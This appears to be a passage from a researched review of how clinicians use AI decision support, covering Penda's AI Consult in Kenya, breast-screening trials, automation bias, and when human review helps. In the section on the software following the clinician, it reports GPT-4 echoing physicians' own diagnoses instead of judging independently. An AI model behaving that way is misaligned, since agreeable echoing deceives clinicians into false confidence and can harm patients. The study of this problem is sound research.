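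In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on good advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from that period. In 62 per cent of them, the clinician changed nothing in the record after the AI's feedback. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed by the end. Penda relied on clinicians to make every decision, but they did not reliably filter out the bad advice.

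The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

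Penda's developers first planned to run the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, they found that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so they moved the check to the moment when the clinician finishes typing. A clinician may see a decision as final once she has told the patient, even if it can legally and technically be changed until the pharmacist hands over the medicine.

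### The 2025 study and the coaching

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

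During the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. The AI Consult group also made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests.

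The software alone did not produce the improvement. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, for whom the software recorded warnings without displaying them. In both groups, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with at least one unresolved red warning. That month's reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, small enough to be due to chance.

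Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, managers contacted clinicians who rarely acted on warnings, and everyone learned how they ranked against their peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group.

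In the same early weeks as the coaching, Penda's engineers also fixed slow responses and warnings that did not reliably appear, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. One infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during this period. The software had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

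The evidence on patients' health was weaker. Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8 per cent of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. The median visit took 16 minutes with the AI and 13 without it.

The error figures also need some caution because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. Raters judged the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller records, so a clinician using it might score better than a colleague who did the same examination but did not write it down. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

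### The randomised trial

A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), tested AI Consult in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

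Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). The mix of clinics differed between the groups, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small improvement. The researchers estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

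As in the earlier study, the written records improved. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. That result is in the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not change.

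Agweyu and colleagues also looked at how clinicians responded to 1,000 red warnings. The expert panel rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases.

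Some of those overrides may have been better than they looked. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. A panel that reads only the notes can also miss a reason the clinician never wrote down. Still, there were 716 unjustified responses, so much good advice probably went unused. Unlike Penda in 2025, the trial added no incentives to act on warnings, so it tested the tool as clinicians would ordinarily use it. It is unknown whether patients would have done better with more coaching.

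Clinicians in the control group may also have kept habits they had learned from AI Consult, which would make the two groups more alike. Penda had offered the first version throughout its clinics in 2024, and the trial began four days after the previous study ended.

### Better records and better care

Both Kenyan studies found better records but no clear evidence of healthier patients. An experiment in Kano, Nigeria, suggests one reason. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers to examine patients, draft a plan, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and afterwards compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

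The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the feedback helped. Academic physicians who read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that were negative.

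The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The feedback improved somewhat when the model received the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

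The Kano study was a hard test because the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77 per cent of these patients to a physician. Even so, its result weakens any claim based on reviewers reading notes, including the error reductions that Korom and colleagues report. This is because feedback can make a plan more consistent with the record while the record remains incomplete.

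### Correcting the machine and prompting the person

With a concept bottleneck model or Rhino-Cyt, the clinician has to find the machine's mistakes. She can use what she knows about the patient, but when a program has classified hundreds of cells, she has a lot to check. Any error she misses goes into the diagnosis.

AI Consult checks every visit for problems rather than relying on the clinician to look for them. The clinician has already examined the patient and formed her own view, so if the software misses something, the patient still gets the care the clinician would have given without it. Prompts can catch things that a tired person overlooks. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a Nairobi clinician who said that without AI Consult she would have sent home a child with a heart problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One child in thousands of visits would hardly change a trial's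 failure rate, though the benefit to that child could be large.

AI Consult can check only what the clinician has typed. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, and in three of those cases the tool could not have helped because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient left early. A green light can also give false reassurance. The physician panel found a diagnostic error in about 20 per cent of visits that ended with a green light for diagnosis, and in 46 per cent of those that ended with a red light. By the panel's assessment, clinicians who kept their diagnosis despite a warning were therefore right slightly more often than not.

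Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice. But there is limited room to improve the trial's red warnings, since its panel found more than nine in ten of them sound. Clinicians acted fully on fewer than one in five of the red warnings despite their quality.

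## Breast screening: where the AI is placed among the readers

AI Consult gives feedback after a clinician has written something down. Breast screening programmes have tried several other arrangements on far more patients, and they can count the cancers that are found later. A radiologist reads a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of both breasts, and makes a narrow decision either to clear the woman until her next screening or to recall her for more tests.

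### Double reading and the places an AI can take

Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides. In southern Sweden the second reader can see what the first decided. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 women. It also requires twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

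Even when two readers check each mammogram, they miss some cancers. Cancers found between one screening and the next, called interval cancers, tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. When researchers review the earlier mammograms, they find that 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers were visible as highly suspicious signs.

An AI system can enter this process at several points. Before anyone reads the mammograms, it can sort them by risk to determine how many radiologists will see each one. During the reading, it can mark suspicious spots. It can also alert a radiologist only after she has called a mammogram normal, if its own analysis found the mammogram suspicious. Or it can replace one of the two readers, in which case a person considers its result only if the case goes to arbitration, where colleagues settle it.

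### MASAI: sorting and marking

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI for both sorting and marking. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading after their images were taken. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to choose it.

The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7 per cent of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The riskiest 1 per cent carried a flag, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false.

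*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

The AI sorted the women well. Lång and colleagues found that, among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 208 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers were in the 2,875 women who scored 10, and only six were in the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7. But these figures leave out any cancer that both the software and the single reader missed, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

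*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (margin of error 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers with AI, given the saving in work. The result met that standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

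Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (the rates imply about 82, compared with 93 in the control group). Randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones would probably have surfaced at a later screening, or never. Early detection may spare a woman harsher treatment, but treating a cancer that would never have troubled her only does harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which is somewhat reassuring. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure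 deaths or overdiagnosis.

The radiologists recalled only 39 per cent of the women with the special flag, despite the instruction, and Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms down. But the designers also wanted the software to influence the radiologists, which Lång and colleagues call taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces. Knowing that a mammogram scored 10 should make a radiologist look harder, and knowing that it scored 2 should make them slower to raise a false alarm. Every radiologist in the AI group had the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. It also tested only one product on one make of X-ray machine, with mostly experienced readers.

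### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. If at least one did, the woman was counted in the AI group.

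The viewer tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened them. It also had what its makers call a safety net. For the most suspicious mammograms, the software gave no alert until the radiologist recorded the mammogram as normal, then showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

The software classed 3,959 of the AI group's 260,739 mammograms as suspicious enough for the safety net. In 2,233 of these cases, a radiologist called the images normal and saw the alert. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. Another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating slightly when they say the cancers would otherwise have been missed. In the other 1,156 cases, the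 radiologists did not change their assessment, and only follow-up will show how often they were right.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly for its better tools for examining difficult images. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for it by weighting cases according to the AI's tag and the radiologists who read them. Several checks supported the correction, but it can't give the certainty of random assignment. Vara, which makes the AI software, had staff on the research team.

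The "normal" tag needs as much scrutiny as the safety net, because it may lead radiologists to read less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with no AI result. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms. In the control group, where they did not use the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 that the software had also classed as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which cases to read with AI, so chance or selection could explain the gap. But less careful reading would produce the same pattern, and the safety net can't catch those missed cancers because the software classed the images as normal. Even if all 16 or so were missed because of the tag, they would be far fewer than the 204 cancers found after an alert.

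### Replacing one of the readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues. The people who settle disagreements between readers can still overrule the AI.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision for 45,602 women, replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google system, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Using the AI halved the human readings before arbitration but raised the number of arbitrations by 53 per cent. Final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers.

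Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged 32 per cent of the women who later developed an interval cancer, compared with 15 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration the figures were 9 and 6 per cent. Arbitration removed a great many false alarms, but also much of the AI's advantage. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had located the cancer, the AI had marked the wrong place.

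Readers may also be warier of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists a first reader's marks, from either a person or an AI, on 220 women's mammograms. The odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and radiologists corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first, because it raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

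The radiologists were better at clearing false alarms than at catching missed cancers. With human and AI first readers combined, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of 52 missed cancers. A mark shows the second reader where to look, but finding a cancer the first reader missed means searching the whole image.

### What wrong suggestions do in experiments

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that AI can mislead radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings. For each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023),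 gives the size of each group.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment leaves little doubt that radiologists can be swayed, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez notes that the experiment used no real AI, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The task also required finer distinctions than screening does, since a radiologist who chose a neighbouring category was marked wrong even if her decision about recall would have been the same. Dratsch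 and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so if the right suggestions raised the scores in the middle column, the table overstates the harm done by the wrong ones.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real product and did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent.

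False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, whereas automation bias would be expected to lower it. The scores next to the marks may explain some of the rise, since a low score could reassure readers despite the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read it unaided. The AI also marked it but rated the chance of cancer at 35 per cent at most, and only two readers then recalled her.

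Experience may protect readers more in other kinds of imaging. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of the scans with false findings unremarkable when they read without AI, and 23 per cent when they read with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent both times. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this result qualifies the one from Cologne but does not overturn it.

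### How both findings can be true

Software errors are much rarer in screening than in these experiments. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software marks 60 of the cancers and misses 10. Suppose also that the readers are as easily misled as those Taib and colleagues tested, so that with AI they find 4 of the 10 missed cancers instead of the 7 they would have found alone. If the marks raise their success on the other 60 from 75 to 90 per cent, they find 54 of those cancers instead of 45. Overall, using AI makes them miss 3 cancers they would have found alone and find 9 they would have missed. But the software in the experiment missed 14 of 40 cancers. At that rate it would miss about 25 of the 70, and the same readers would lose 8 cancers and gain about 7. The result changes only because the software makes more errors, since the readers' automation bias is the same in both cases.

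The number of radiologists who read each mammogram also matters. In Dratsch's study, each radiologist gave a final answer alone. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram, and for 59 per cent of the AI group only one of them used the AI viewer. The other could not see the AI's results in that viewer and had a separate chance to notice a cancer. MASAI offered less of this protection, because 92 per cent of the mammograms had a single reader. Those women were safe mainly because so few of them had cancer. If the software had sorted the mammograms badly, there would have been no second radiologist to catch a cancer the first one missed.

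Designs also differ in when the suggestion appears. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, explains that marks shown after a radiologist's own search leave that search intact, whereas marks shown from the start may change how she looks. MASAI's hidden marks and PRAIM's safety net both appear after the radiologist's own search. The safety net has the further advantage of appearing only when she has found nothing, so a wrong alert can cause an unnecessary recall but can't lead her to dismiss a cancer she has seen. In Dratsch's study, by contrast, radiologists saw the suggested category before they gave their own.

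This explanation is plausible but untested in these programmes, since neither varied the timing. Both also showed radiologists some of the AI's output before the reading began, MASAI through its risk score and PRAIM through its "normal" tag. This could lead radiologists to look less closely when the software has found nothing, a danger that Taib and colleagues measured.

A low error rate can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites that did not affect patients' care. The new mammograms differed enough from the earlier data that the alert threshold needed recalibrating. An editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after a software update,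 and recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on its own patients' images.

Radiologists may change too, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could themselves lead to over-reliance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how users adapt over time. MASAI's radiologists returned to ordinary double reading whenever randomisation required it, which may have kept them practised at searching images themselves. In a programme that uses AI for every mammogram, they would do no ordinary double reading.

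## Diagnosis with language models and other AI: who should judge first

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists searched the images before seeing some of the AI's findings, but neither study tested whether that order helped. Other researchers have directly compared making a judgment before and after seeing the AI's, mostly using vignettes (short written accounts of a patient). Requiring users to commit to their own judgment first is usually called cognitive forcing. It is meant to reduce automation bias, since a doctor who has already written "kidney stone" has her own opinion to compare with the software's. The risk is that she may stick with her diagnosis even when the software is right.

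### Physicians with a model that outscores them

Much of this work responds to a surprising result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave vignettes to 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. All could use their usual reference sources, and some, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual sources.

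Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians did not know how to question the model. The physicians may instead have read its advice but given it too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* favours this second explanation, arguing that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions that conflict with their first impression.

Radiology provides some support for it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays. The AI alone ranked images more accurately than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar calls the cause "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

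### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how physicians and the model work together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case itself, set its diagnoses beside the physician's, point out where the two differed and critique both. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Of these, 39 were residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 had finished it. Each had an hour to work through up to six of the vignettes Goh had used. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the model at the start and could use its analysis while writing their answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers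 into the model, and finally kept or revised their answers.

Physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where the answer came from. Answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who answered | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
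| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with either way of using the AI than with ordinary sources. The three-point gap between the two ways could be due to chance, as the trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points but not three. The AI alone had the highest average, and a median of about 90 per cent, but its lead over the physicians using it could also be due to chance.

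If cognitive forcing had worked as expected, the AI-second group would have done better, but it did not. The AI-first group did better by about 9 per cent, or roughly a third of a point, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which together carried four of the 19 points. This is probably because the model was usually right about these cases, and physicians who are swayed by good advice will score well. The trial included no planted errors, so it does not show what would happen with bad advice.

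The AI still misled some physicians. In the AI-second group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Physicians also caught some of the AI's mistakes. One pointed out that it had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F.

No separate group worked without AI, which weakens the comparison with ordinary sources. The 75 per cent is the AI-second group's score before they saw the model's opinion. Some of their later improvement may have come from going over the case again rather than from the AI.

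Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to their design because GPT-4 alone and physicians alone scored about the same as in Goh's trial. But the two trials' participants also differed in their experience with generative AI. About a third of Goh's had never used it, compared with 8 per cent of Everett's. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the customised one would separate the two explanations.

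### When the software follows the clinician

In the AI-second order, the physician pasted their answers into the same message as the case, so the answers could influence the model's analysis. The designers had tried to prevent this by instructing the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers.

The researchers checked whether the instruction worked by comparing the model's "independent" diagnoses with those the physicians had submitted. In 14 of 29 AI-second cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When they compared the same physicians' diagnoses with the model's lists from the AI-first group, where it had seen only the case, all three appeared in 1 of 29. For next steps, the figures were 15 and 7 of 29. The researchers thought of this check after the trial, and it covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses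 is too large to be explained by chance.

Agreement between two independent opinions is evidence that they are right. A physician who suspects a blood clot in the lung and then finds it on the AI's list will reasonably become more confident. But if the AI listed it only because she typed it, its agreement gives her no new evidence, and she may skip the test that would have shown she was wrong. Everett and colleagues link this problem to training language models on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement.

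Software could avoid this fault by giving the model only the case, storing its analysis, and then adding the physician's answers. Both opinions would then be independent. AI-first keeps only the model's opinion independent, while AI-second, as Everett's group built it, did so only for the physician's.

Other studies offer mixed evidence on whether the clinician or the AI should judge first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. The analysis also found that human-AI teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

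### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Training is an obvious remedy for misplaced trust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The study randomly assigned 44 of them to two equal groups and gave each physician six vignettes, with the option of consulting advice from GPT-4o. The advice was sound throughout for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

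The physicians given sound advice averaged about 85 per cent, and those given flawed advice about 73 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the cases where they appeared.

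The study shows that AI's mistakes can still mislead physicians who have taken a course on it. It can't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it also lacks a comparison without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice improving performance rather than bad advice harming it. The tool in the study was also wrong in half its cases, and most hospitals would soon stop using a tool with that error rate.

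The same group plans to test a different remedy in a trial registered as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Lahore University of Management Sciences). As one part of the trial, the group will tell physicians how accurate the model generally is before they use it. That could help physicians decide how much to trust the model overall, but they would still have to work out which answers are wrong.

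### The case for cognitive forcing, and a failing AI

The best-known experiment in favour of cognitive forcing tested people recruited online, not clinicians. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Everett and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked them to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they also tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

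*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, which the Everett team also cite, found a drawback to having clinicians judge first. Veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first seems to have made them more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

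If so, cognitive forcing should help most when the AI is failing badly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports an experiment that tested this. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent at the start to about 58 per cent at the end.

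In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw on the screen. The mismatch could have alerted physicians that something had broken, but they still did not reliably override the AI. Only 6 of the 48 said unprompted that the system had become worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

A change in an AI's reliability is hard for a physician to notice because she rarely learns the right answer immediately and can only see that she and the AI disagree more often. Suppose each case has two possible answers and she is right 80 per cent of the time by herself. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with a 90 per cent reliable AI in about 26 cases out of 100, and with a 60 per cent reliable one in about 44. She might well miss that change over a dozen cases. A hospital that pools thousands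 of decisions could see it easily, and Neely reports that the researchers recommend this kind of monitoring.

But the same physician would disagree with an AI that is always wrong in 80 cases out of 100, which should be hard to miss. Few noticed, which suggests that their judgments were not independent of the AI's answer and that it was affecting how they interpreted the sound.

One group in the experiment had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, which should have prevented that. But this did not improve their performance. In the final block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Stubbornness can't explain this result, because a physician who rejects more suggestions should do better when every suggestion is wrong.

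The physicians' first judgments may partly explain the gap. Cognitive forcing can protect a good first judgment from bad advice, but it doesn't make the first judgment good, and mismatched sounds and pictures may have misled the physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer. Those shown the AI first may have noticed sooner that its answer didn't fit what they were hearing. The gap might also be partly due to chance, since only 48 physicians were divided between the two orders.

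The experiment covered one narrow skill, and 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. A gradual failure would probably be even harder for an individual to notice, though it would do less harm at any one time.

### Use over a long shift

These experiments lasted about an hour, and participants had agreed to use the AI or at least have it available, whereas an emergency doctor can stop opening it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. Yesil (2026) reports the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100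 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

Over the four weeks, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 per cent. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell during each shift, by 28 per cent for every hour worked. At that rate, a doctor who used it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would use it for about one in five after four hours and one in fifteen after eight. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

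Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures would look similar if departments became busier later in a shift. Doctors also used SHAKED selectively, with odds of use about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, so some may have stopped opening it for patients whose cases they thought were straightforward. If they chose well, the decline did patients little harm.

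The decline does count against designs that require more work from clinicians. Cognitive forcing adds a step to every case, and so does the discussion in Everett's trial, where physicians spent more than ten minutes on each vignette. If doctors skip a tool that takes one click, they are unlikely to write out a provisional diagnosis for it at the end of a night shift. If the hospital requires one, they may type only a word or two to clear the screen.

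Short trials also miss slower changes in behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish a tool's immediate effect on a first-time user from its habituation effect, which is the further change once that person has used it on every earlier case. The vignette experiments measure little more than the immediate effect, whereas a hospital that buys the tool will mostly see the habituation effect.

### The arithmetic of review

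Whoever judges first, the clinician usually has the last word, and her review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that she catches and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns, and if she puts right every error she catches, the condition is

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and a physician reviewing its answers wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors, and the physician wrongly overturns 45 of its 900 correct answers. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more than 45 of the AI's 100, which a competent physician might do.

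Now suppose that a better model is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, and the reviewer is the same. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 20 errors, and the reviewer wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct answers. Even if she catches all 20 errors, her review results in 29 more errors than the model would have made alone.

Rearranging the condition shows what a useful reviewer needs:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

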